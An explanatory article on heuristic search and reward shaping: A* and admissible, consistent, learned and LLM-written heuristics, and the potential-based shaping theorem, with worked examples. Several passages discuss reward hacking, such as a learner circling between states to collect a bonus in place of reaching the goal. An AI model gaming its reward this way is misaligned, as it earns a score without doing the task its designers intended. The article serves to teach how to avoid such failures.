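# Heuristic search theory and the safe use of progress signals in training

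## Learners, rewards and estimates of progress

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent or a learner, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward that matters often comes late or rarely, such as when the game ends in a win, the robot gets the cup onto the shelf, or the program passes its tests. Engineers therefore often add a progress signal, an extra number meant to show how close the agent is to finishing.

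Heuristic search, an older branch of artificial intelligence that finds routes through maps, mazes and puzzles, relies on estimates of the same kind. A search program uses its estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next, and a poor estimate makes it waste time or return a worse route. Poor estimates matter more in reinforcement learning, where the trainer uses the estimate as reward, because the learner may learn to do something other than the intended task.

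### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule for the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state. If a time limit ends the episode, the state where it stops also counts as terminal.

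The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field). Discounting favours reaching rewards sooner, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode might never end.

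The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (expected V*(s′)),  V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a.

Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally without planning ahead, by picking the action with the largest entry in each state.

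### A graph with four states

A small example illustrates these definitions. It has a start S, two places A and B on the way, and a goal G, where the episode ends. Each move has a cost, which is a negative reward. With γ = 1, the action values are as follows.

| Move | Cost | Q* of the move |
|---|---|---|
| S→A | 1 | −5 |
| S→B | 3 | −6 |
| A→S | 1 | −6 |
| A→B | 1 | −4 |
| B→G | 3 | −3 |

The best route is S-A-B-G, at cost 5. The route S-B-G has fewer moves but costs 6. The true remaining costs are 5 at S, 4 at A, 3 at B and 0 at G, so V* is −5, −4, −3 and 0. The move from A back to S is never worth making, but it lets a learner cycle between S and A.

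The discount factor is part of the task and can change which policy is optimal. At γ = 0.5, the trip S-A-B-G has a discounted cost of 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, while shuttling between S and A forever costs only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The same holds for any γ below two-thirds, because the discounted cost of the last move to G is then greater than the total discounted cost of shuttling forever from that step on.

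### Two ways to learn from rewards

Q-learning keeps a running guess Q(s,a) for every state and action, in a table or in a neural network. After each move it compares the old guess with what has just happened, the reward plus the discounted best guess for the next state, and shifts the guess part of the way:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Here η is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Each update uses the reward from one move, and a distant reward affects earlier guesses through the guesses for the states in between. The learner usually takes the action with the highest current guess, but it sometimes moves at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

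Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a function with many parameters, usually a neural network, that outputs a probability for each action. The learner plays out whole episodes, and each update raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the return that followed. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that returns above the baseline raise an action's probability and returns below it lower the probability. Language-model training often uses a group-relative form, in which the model attempts one task several times and the update weights each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. According to Murphy, policy gradients settle at a local optimum for many common kinds of policy but can be slow because their estimates are noisy, whereas Q-learning may never settle once an approximation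 replaces the table.

### Why a reward at the end slows learning

Suppose that the only reward on the graph were 1 for entering G, with γ = 0.9, every table entry at zero, and η = 1 so that each update overwrites the old guess. A Q-learner that walks S-A-B-G changes one entry on its first trip: B→G becomes 1. A second identical trip raises A→B to 0.9, and a third raises S→A to 0.81. On a task of a thousand steps this would take a thousand trips. Some methods carry a reward back over many steps at once, which shortens the delay, but they have nothing to carry until the learner has reached G at least once. (The new reward also changes the task. It ignores costs, so S→B, worth 0.9, now beats S→A.)

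Replacing the goal reward with a penalty for each step does not solve this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) applied reinforcement learning to planning problems, where a program must find a sequence of actions that achieves a stated goal. They describe two common set-ups: a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, or −1 on every step until the goal. They class both as sparse because neither indicates that one sequence of actions is better than another until one succeeds. They chose the penalty because it tends to produce better exploration. When the learner's estimates start at zero, every action it has tried looks worse than those it has not.

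A reward can be called "sparse" because it is late, arriving after a long sequence of actions, or because it is rare, so that few sequences ever earn it. Few writers distinguish the two, and *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) observes that only a handful of studies define the term at all. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, built a model simple enough to solve exactly in which the two vary independently. An agent chooses a series of velocities and collects most of its reward only if it ends up near a target. It learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. If x is the distance between the agent's average starting endpoint and the target, in units of the target's effective width, then for large x the training time grows roughly as e^(x²/2)/x². By that formula, starting six widths away instead of four makes training almost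 ten thousand times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. A late reward only adds a second, fairly short phase in which the agent straightens its path after it has learned to reach the target.

The main obstacle in this model is the rarity of success, so a progress signal should help most where a beginner almost never succeeds. The model probably understates how hard it is to learn from late rewards. It assumes so many episodes per update that the noise averages out, but in practice noise is much of what makes long episodes hard. It also gives each time step its own parameters, which Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic but necessary for the mathematics.

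In a milder case from crystallography, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation and compared two rewards. The sparse reward gave −1 per step and +100 for reaching the target; the dense reward also scored the direction and size of each turn. Over five training runs, the agent with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed as well by the end. It evidently reached the target by chance often enough to learn from the sparse reward.

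The extreme case is common with language models. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and the update has no direction. *Tev* (2026), which trains language-model agents on long computer tasks, notes that group-relative methods discard such groups. The trainer must then either choose easier tasks, which limits difficulty to what the model can already sometimes finish, or find a reward that distinguishes one failure from another.

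### Heuristics and potentials

A progress estimate is any number that a person, program or model gives for how close a state is to the goal. It might be the distance on a map, the share of tests that a program passes, or a model's score for a photograph. Some estimates, like distance, fall as the state gets closer to the goal, while others, like the share of tests passed, rise, and this difference often causes confusion.

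A heuristic h(s) estimates the remaining cost from s to the goal, so lower is better. This suits search, which minimises cost. A potential Φ(s) estimates how good s is, so higher is better, which suits a learner because it maximises reward. Setting Φ = −h turns a heuristic into a potential, as Gehring and colleagues do. Hahsler, in *Reward Engineering*, a set of university lecture slides, suggests the negative distance to the goal as a potential for a maze and compares it to A*, the standard algorithm for finding shortest paths with a heuristic. On the example graph, a perfect heuristic gives 5, 4, 3 and 0 for S, A, B and G, and the matching potential is V*.

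That last equality depends on γ = 1. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) uses it directly. With a reward that counts steps and no discount, learning the optimal value amounts to learning the true remaining cost, which a planner can use as its heuristic. However, the value of a dead end then diverges to minus infinity, so in practice the method cuts episodes short and gives dead ends a large fixed penalty.

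Gehring and colleagues show that, with a discount factor γ, a state n unit-cost steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) rather than −n. At γ = 0.9, a state five steps away has a value of −4.10. States 50 and 100 steps away have values of −9.95 and −10.00, which are nearly equal although one state is twice as far from the goal. Even a perfect heuristic must therefore be corrected to match the value the learner is trying to learn, so Gehring and colleagues discount the heuristic too.

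### Adding an estimate or using it as the reward

The true reward is the reward that defines the task before anyone adds a progress signal. A trainer can add an estimate of progress to the true reward or replace the true reward with the estimate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward shaping as the first option, in which an auxiliary signal supplements the original task reward.

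In the example graph, whether progress rewards are added to the true rewards or replace them affects whether the learner prefers the lower-cost route. Suppose the heuristic is perfect, γ = 1, and each move earns a progress reward equal to the drop in h. (Rewarding differences in this way is the idea behind potential-based shaping.) The route S-A-B-G earns 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and S-B-G earns 2 + 3 = 5. Added to the true rewards of −5 and −6, these progress rewards give totals of 0 and −1, so the learner still prefers S-A-B-G. If the progress rewards are the whole reward, the routes tie at 5 and the learner has no reason to prefer the lower-cost one. It could even do a hundred laps between S and A first, since each lap gains 1 and loses 1, and still score 5 on reaching G. This happens even with a perfect heuristic because the reward no longer includes the costs of the moves.

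Replacing a task's reward with a measure of progress can still be sound when the measure is the objective itself and not an estimate of it. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) trains a learner to steer a local search solver, a program that improves a candidate solution through small changes. The reward for each change is the resulting fall in the solution's cost. The paper derives this reward from the formula for potential-based shaping by setting the initial reward to zero. But every policy is equally good under a zero reward, so shaping has no task to preserve. The reward is justified instead because the solver's purpose is to lower that cost.

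A learner's distance to its goal can usually only be estimated. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) discusses using a distance as the reward in tasks that would otherwise reward the learner only for being within some tolerance of its goal. According to the survey, this makes the reward less sparse but may create artificial local optima or bias the policy towards worse strategies. For instance, a reward based on straight-line distance in a building favours a learner that stands against the wall nearest the goal, even when the door is on the other side of the room.

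A progress term added to the true reward can also end up replacing it during training. *Tev* cites a result by Wang (2026) on group-relative training with an added progress term. When every attempt in a group fails, the true reward is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the progress term becomes the whole objective. If the term does not match the task, training collapses. This replacement happens on the hard tasks that the term was added to help with. Some trainers shift the balance between the two signals on purpose. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tests, among other conditions, a curriculum that begins with dense rewards and moves to sparse ones.

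### Three questions about any progress signal

A signal has the property of policy invariance if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task. A carelessly chosen bonus does not have this property. For example, if the learner gets a bonus of 3 every time it enters A, each lap from S to A and back nets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so with γ = 1 circling forever is better than reaching the goal.

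The speed of learning depends on whether the estimate directs an untrained learner towards states from which success is likely, and on how the learning algorithm uses the estimate. Leaving the optimum unchanged does not by itself speed up learning, since a signal of zero everywhere also leaves it unchanged.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that does not achieve the task the score stands for. The circling learner does this because the bonus changed which behaviour was optimal. Reward hacking can also occur when the optimum is unchanged, because training often stops well short of it, and a partly trained learner may have found only the behaviour that the signal rewards.

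## How graph search uses an estimate of remaining cost

Unlike a learner, a search program is given the effect and cost of every move in advance, so it can plan a whole route before moving. But it can examine only a tiny fraction of the states in a large problem such as Rubik's Cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹, so it uses a heuristic to choose which ones to examine. The heuristic is not part of the cost of the route the program returns, so a bad heuristic can do harm only by misdirecting the search.

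### The A* algorithm

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. At the time, the methods that guaranteed a cheapest path made no use of knowledge about the particular problem, and the methods that used such knowledge generally came without a guarantee. A* combines the two by giving each state s the score

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

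where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path to s found so far and h(s) is the heuristic. The score estimates the cost of a complete route through s. The program keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet examined, and works as follows.

1. Put the start on the open list, with g = 0.
2. Take the state with the lowest f off the open list. If it is a goal, stop and return the path that led to it.
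3. Otherwise expand the state: mark it closed and work out what it costs to reach each neighbouring state by this path. If a neighbour is new, or the cost is lower than its current g, record the new g and put the neighbour on the open list.
4. Go back to step 2.

Step 3 puts a closed state back on the open list when the program has found a lower-cost path to it, which is called reopening. The program then has to expand the state again to update the path costs of the states beyond it. A* stops when it takes a goal off the open list, not when it first reaches one, because it may find a lower-cost path in between.

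If h is zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds a lowest-cost path but searches outward from the start in every direction. Dropping g instead gives greedy best-first search, which follows only the heuristic. On the example graph, greedy search returns the wrong route even with a perfect heuristic. From S it can move to A, where the remaining cost is 4, or to B, where it is 3. It ignores the cost of the move itself, which is 1 to A and 3 to B, so it picks B and reaches G at a total cost of 6 instead of 5. The learner rewarded only for progress had the same problem.

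### Admissible and consistent heuristics

Let h*(s) be the true cost of the cheapest path from s to a goal. A heuristic is admissible if, for every state s,

h(s) ≤ h*(s).

It is consistent if h is zero at every goal and, for every move from s to s′ at cost c(s,s′),

h(s) ≤ c(s,s′) + h(s′).

In other words, a move may lower the estimate by no more than the move costs.

Hart and colleagues use the example of road travel between cities, with the straight-line distance to the destination as the heuristic. It is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line, and consistent because of the triangle inequality. They then number the cities and change the heuristic to 1 for the even-numbered ones. It is still admissible, as long as no even-numbered city is closer than 1 to the destination, but it is no longer consistent, because the estimate can fall from 8 to 1 on a road of length 6.

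Every consistent heuristic is admissible. To see this, take a cheapest path from s to a goal, with move costs c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, and apply the consistency condition to each move in turn:

h(s) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ + 0 = h*(s).

If no path leads from s to a goal, h*(s) is infinite, so h(s) cannot exceed it. An admissible heuristic need not be consistent, as the spoiled road heuristic shows. Consistency is often easier to prove than admissibility because it concerns one move at a time, whereas admissibility concerns every route from a state to the goal.

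### Why A* returns a cheapest path

Suppose that each state has finitely many neighbours and that every move costs at least some fixed positive amount. Let P be a lowest-cost path from the start to a goal, and let C* be its cost. Hart and colleagues' proof that A* finds a path of cost C* relies on the fact that, until A* stops, the open list always contains some state n on P for which g(n) is already the lowest possible cost of reaching n from the start.

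At first, that state is the start. Later, it is the state that comes right after the last closed state on P with a correct g. When A* expanded that closed state, it gave the next state on P a correct g too. The next state cannot be closed, or it would itself be the last closed state with a correct g, so it must be on the open list. This step of the proof requires A* to reopen closed states when it finds a better path to them. Otherwise, the next state might already be closed with a g that is too high, and A* would discard the better path.

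If h is admissible, then

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*.

Suppose A* has found a path to a goal that costs more than C*. Since h is zero at the goal, the goal's f equals the cost of that path, which is higher than f(n). A* therefore takes n off the list before the goal, so it cannot stop with a suboptimal path. It eventually stops because only finitely many paths cost C* or less.

A consistent heuristic makes reopening unnecessary. Suppose A* were about to expand a state s whose g(s) is too high. By the same observation, applied to a cheapest path to s, some earlier state n on that path is on the open list with a correct g. Let c(n,s) be the cost of the rest of the path from n to s. Consistency, added up along it, gives h(n) ≤ c(n,s) + h(s), so

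f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + c(n,s) + h(s) < g(s) + h(s) = f(s).

A* would therefore have chosen n instead of s. It follows that A* expands a state only after finding the cheapest path to it, and never needs to go back. (With a consistent heuristic, A* is equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph where each move costs c(s,s′) + h(s′) − h(s).)

Hart and colleagues also proved that, with a consistent heuristic and apart from ties, A* expands no more states than any other algorithm that uses the same information and guarantees a lowest-cost path. An algorithm that skipped a state with f below C* could not rule out a lower-cost path through that state.

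### Three heuristics on the example graph

The lowest-cost route on the example graph is S-A-B-G, with cost 5, and the alternative, S-B-G, has cost 6. The table shows A* running with three heuristics. Each cell gives the state A* expands, with its f in brackets, followed by the resulting open list.

| Step | Consistent: S 4, A 3, B 2, G 0 | Admissible, inconsistent: S 4, A 4, B 0, G 0 | Overestimating: S 4, A 7, B 2, G 0 |
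|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (4); open: A 4, B 5 | S (4); open: B 3, A 5 | S (4); open: B 5, A 8 |
| 2 | A (4); open: B 4 | B (3); open: A 5, G 6 | B (5); open: G 6, A 8 |
| 3 | B (4); open: G 5 | A (5); open: B 2, G 6 | G (6); stop at cost 6 |
| 4 | G (5); stop at cost 5 | B (2); open: G 5 | |
| 5 | | G (5); stop at cost 5 | |

With the consistent heuristic, A* expands each state once. It first reaches B directly at cost 3, but it finds the cheaper path through A while B is still on the open list, so it only has to update B's entry.

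The second heuristic is never too high, but it falls by 4 both on the move from A to B, which costs 1, and on the move from S to B, which costs 3. B therefore looks better than it should, and A* expands it too early. When A* later finds the cheaper path through A, it has to reopen B and expand it again. If the program doesn't allow reopening, it discards the cheaper path to B, takes G off the list at 6 and returns the worse route.

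The third heuristic estimates the remaining cost from A as 7, when it is actually 4. A* then scores any route through A at 8 or more, finds the route that costs 6, and stops without expanding A. Reopening cannot help because A* never finds the better path.

A small overestimate would have been harmless here. If h(A) were 4.5, A would have an f of 5.5, and A* would expand it before accepting a route that costs 6. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A**, prove more generally that when A* may reopen states, the cost of its answer exceeds C* by at most the largest overestimate on the optimal path. In the third trace that bound is 3, and the answer exceeds C* by 1. The proof follows from the one above. If h overestimates by at most e along P, then f(n) is at most C* + e, so A* cannot stop with a route that costs more than C* + e. Overestimates away from the optimal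 path therefore do not affect the quality of the answer.

When A* is not allowed to reopen states, the available bound is looser. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite a 2014 result by Valenzano and colleagues that the excess cost is at most the sum of the inconsistencies along the optimal path after its first move. A move's inconsistency is the amount by which the drop in the estimate exceeds the move's cost. In the second trace, the bound is again 3 and the actual loss is 1. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions*, extended the bound to searches that reopen states. This needed a separate proof because reopening sometimes makes the answer worse.

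### What inconsistency costs

With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A* still finds a lowest-cost path, but it may take much longer. In 1977 Martelli constructed a family of graphs in which each additional state doubles the work. *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) traces the six-state graph, where A* makes 16 expansions before it reaches the goal, including eight of the same state. A state on the lowest-cost path has a very high estimate, so A* expands it only after exploring everything else. A* then finds lower-cost paths to all the states it has already explored and has to repeat the whole sequence.

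Martelli also devised B, a variant of A* whose expansions grow at most with the square of the number of states. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) introduces an algorithm with a better bound.

For decades researchers took results like Martelli's as a reason to avoid inconsistent heuristics. Felner and colleagues showed that the exponential case is very artificial, because it needs costs and estimates that grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose all costs are whole numbers and Δ is their greatest common divisor. Each time A* reopens a state, it has found a path to it that costs at least Δ less. After k reopenings, the last path costs at least kΔ less than the first. A* can only have delayed following that last path for so long if some state on it had an estimate of at least kΔ. So if no move costs more than m, and A* expands N different states, the total number of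 expansions is at most N + Nm(N − 1)/Δ. For a fixed m, this is at most quadratic in N.

Inconsistent estimates can still slow the search considerably in practice. Felner and colleagues tested A* on 75 maps from commercial games, with ten heuristics of which the program picked one at random in each state. None of the ten was ever lower than the usual map-distance heuristic, but the random choice made the estimates inconsistent, and A* needed almost ten times as many expansions as with map distance. A simple correction fixed this. If a state has an estimate of 10, and a neighbour one unit away has an estimate of 2, then the neighbour's true remaining cost must be at least 9 (provided the move can go both ways), so the program can raise the 2 to 9. With this correction, the random choice did better than map distance and almost as well as taking the highest of all ten estimates in every state,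 while looking up only one.

Inconsistent heuristics turned out to be useful for solving puzzles. Puzzles are usually solved with IDA*, a version of A* that saves memory by not recording closed states. IDA* repeats work whether or not the heuristic is consistent, so inconsistency adds no extra work. Mixing different estimates also makes it more likely that a state with a misleadingly low estimate has a neighbour with a better one, which the program can use to improve the low estimate. In many of the puzzle experiments, replacing one consistent heuristic with one inconsistent heuristic cut the work by more than a factor of ten.

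### Overestimating on purpose

Hart and colleagues suggested that a user who does not need the very best route might choose a heuristic that is sometimes too high. For road travel, they proposed adding the east-west and north-south distances instead of using the straight-line distance. Roads are usually much longer than the straight line, so the search usually still finds the best route with this estimate, and it often expands fewer nodes.

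Weighted A* does the same in a controlled way. It takes an admissible h, multiplies it by a weight w greater than 1, and uses f = g + wh. The earlier proof then gives, for the state n on the cheapest path,

g(n) + wh(n) ≤ g(n) + wh*(n) ≤ w(g(n) + h*(n)) = wC*,

so the answer costs at most w times the optimum. With the consistent heuristic on the example graph and w = 3, A has a score of 1 + 9 = 10 and B a score of 3 + 6 = 9. The program expands B and returns the route that costs 6. The guarantee allows anything up to 15, so the bound can be very loose.

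Weighting usually makes a consistent heuristic inconsistent, as *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) discusses. In the example, tripling the estimates makes the heuristic fall by 3 on the move from S to A, which costs only 1. The bound of w times the optimum still holds even if the program never expands a state twice. Forbidding repeat expansions saves work on each state, but it can lead to a worse route and sometimes to a search through more states.

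### Relaxed problems

Most hand-made admissible heuristics come from an easier version of the problem, with some restriction removed. For example, the straight-line distance is the exact cost of a journey for a traveller who can ignore the roads. In the course notes *Admissibility and consistency*, Cafiero (2026) proves a similar result for the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid. The number of tiles out of place is admissible because each move shifts only one tile. The sum of the tiles' distances from their places is also admissible and is a better estimate.

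A pattern database extends the idea by ignoring part of the puzzle and storing the exact number of moves needed to solve the rest. For Rubik's Cube, one such table covers only the eight corner pieces. Each of its roughly 88 million entries gives the minimum number of moves needed to solve the corners from one arrangement, and solving the whole cube takes at least that many.

According to *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (2018), every heuristic that comes from solving a relaxed problem exactly is consistent. The paper also extends a result by Valtorta. A program that computes its heuristic during the search by running Dijkstra's algorithm on the relaxed problem never does better than one that runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the original problem. Relaxation saves work only when the relaxed problem has a shortcut, such as the formula for straight-line distance, or when many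 searches can share one table of heuristic values.

### Learned heuristics

A neural network can learn to estimate the remaining cost from examples, but ordinary training penalises overestimates no more than underestimates, so the resulting heuristics are inadmissible. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for Rubik's Cube with a loss function that penalises overestimates much more heavily. For the corner table, ordinary training produced overestimates in 2 of 1,000 states, while the new loss produced them in 3 of 10 million, or about 26 of the table's 88 million entries. The network took up 1.9 megabytes and the table 44, but both had an average estimate of 8.76. A table conventionally compressed to the network's size averaged 6.84. For a larger table that tracks seven edge pieces, the new loss produced overestimates in 2 of 100,000 states.

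These rates are informative because a pattern database lists every state of the relaxed puzzle, so a network's errors can be inspected. Without such a table, a trainer must rely on samples. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, also penalises overestimates in training and then subtracts a safety margin from every estimate. To set the margin, Sahay scrambles a solved puzzle with d random moves, compares the network's estimate with d, and takes the largest excess. The tests showed no overestimates. But d is only an upper limit on the true distance, since random moves often undo one another. If ten random moves leave the puzzle six moves from its solution and the network estimates nine, the estimate is three too high but still below d, so the check misses the error. The margin can therefore be too small, although Sahay describes it as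 conservative.

### Heuristics written by language models

Language models can also write a heuristic as a program, which people can read and reason about. Much of this work is in classical planning, where a domain is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and moves, such as stacking blocks. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models for 25 Python heuristics per domain and kept the one that did best on training tasks. A simple planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, compared with 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models evolve heuristics that work across domains, and these beat the best hand-made ones.

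Corrêa and colleagues told the models that the heuristics did not need to be admissible, and used greedy best-first search. Every plan the planner finds is valid because the search makes only legal moves, but a plan may be longer than necessary.

Two groups have since used language models for optimal planning. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung and colleagues (2026) use the model only to write the program that chooses which parts of a task a pattern database keeps. Any choice gives an admissible heuristic, so a poor one can slow the search but cannot make the plan suboptimal.

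*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) lets the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write any heuristic, but requires a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model has to prove that its heuristic is zero at every goal and consistent on every move, from which admissibility follows as above. In one domain, a lift carries passengers to their floors. If W passengers are waiting, R are riding and the lift still has to visit F other floors, the model's heuristic is 2W + R + F. Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, each riding passenger only has to leave, and each floor needs at least one move of the lift. No single action lowers the total by more than one, so the heuristic is consistent.

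A heuristic of zero everywhere would pass the proof requirement, so Pereira and colleagues also required each heuristic to compete with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on training tasks. The model succeeded in all 13 domains, taking an average of $17.30 and 70 minutes for each. The resulting planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion solved 272. On the 595 tasks from established domains that were larger than any training task, it solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. Much of the lead comes from one domain, in which a worker collects spanners along a one-way path and the heuristic detects when too few are left. Scorpion was ahead in five of the 13 domains.

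Each proof depends on assumptions about the domain, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions before every search and rejects tasks that violate them. It rejected three tasks in the tests. The checks also exposed an error in a published training task, which marked a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. But the checks cannot show that the formal description matches the real system. If the description has the wrong moves, a plan proved optimal may still be unsafe or needlessly long.

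## Paying for progress as a difference of potentials

A* uses a heuristic to guide its search without adding it to the cost of any route. A progress reward, however, counts towards the learner's return, so it can change which behaviour is best. In the earlier example, a bonus of 3 for entering A made circling between S and A better than reaching the goal, because the learner received the bonus on every entry and lost nothing on leaving. If the trainer also subtracted 3 whenever the learner left A, a lap from S to A and back would cost 2, just as it does without the bonus, and the learner would gain nothing by circling.

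Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this repair works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let the trainer add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward on every step. The learner then receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any true reward and any transition probabilities, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In tasks with episodes, Φ must also be zero at every terminal state, and γ may then equal 1 if every episode ends.

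The repaired bonus is the case where γ = 1, Φ(A) = 3 and the potential is zero everywhere else.

### Proof by adding up a path

Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last. After T steps the sum is

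γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. If the episode ends at s_T, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), and the learner has no influence over the state it starts in. The result holds on every path, so it also holds on average when moves have random outcomes.

This proves more than the theorem states, because shaping shifts the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and so preserves the order of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, shows that potential-based shaping of the reward is exactly equivalent to a constant shift of the return. Shaping is therefore safe even for a neural network too small to represent the optimal policy, since the best policy it can represent is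 the same with or without shaping.

The word "potential" comes from physics. The work a hiker does against gravity depends on the heights of the start and end of the walk, not on the path between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) turns this comparison into a formal theory, in which shaping is a discounted version of the gradient of a potential.

A loop earns no shaping reward at γ = 1, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is not true in general, although the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that it is. Take the example graph with γ = 0.5 and potentials of −5, −4, −3 and 0 for S, A, B and G. The move from S to A earns 0.5 × (−4) + 5 = 3 in shaping, and the move back earns 0.5 × (−5) + 4 = 1.5, so one lap earns a discounted 3.75. A learner that circles forever collects 5 in shaping, the same as a learner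 that goes straight to G.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The theorem also follows from the equation that defines the optimal action values, known as the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′,a′)].

Here E stands for the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, it can move inside the maximum:

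Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F. The whole line is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Under the conditions above, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

Within a state, shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

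This proof applies to the total reward from every state along the way, not only from the start. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 in the shaped task therefore also falls short by 0.1 in the true task. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

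Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the argument to games in which several learners affect one another's rewards. Each player can have a separate potential without changing the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

### A bad estimate as a potential

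Neither proof assumes that Φ measures progress accurately, so Φ does not have to be admissible or consistent. It can be too high or too low, and it can rise and fall in the wrong places. Trainers who get their estimates from fallible models rely on this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds potentials with a model that interprets images and text, and it cites the theorem as holding whether or not the potential is correct.

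The overestimating heuristic that misled A* is a good test. Its values were 4 at S, 7 at A, 2 at B and 0 at G, although the true remaining cost from A is 4. Setting Φ = −h gives potentials of −4, −7, −2 and 0. With γ = 1, the moves change as follows.

| Move | True cost | Shaping reward F | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| S→B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A→S | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| A→B | 1 | 5 | −4 |
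| B→G | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After shaping, the route S-A-B-G costs 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and S-B-G costs 1 + 1 = 2. Their true costs were 5 and 6, so both have fallen by h(S) = 4, and S-A-B-G is still better by 1. The loop from S to A and back still costs 4 − 2 = 2, although the move back to S now has a negative cost.

The size of the error does not affect the optimum. If h(A) were 1,000, the three moves of the better route would cost 997, −997 and 1, and the total would still be 1.

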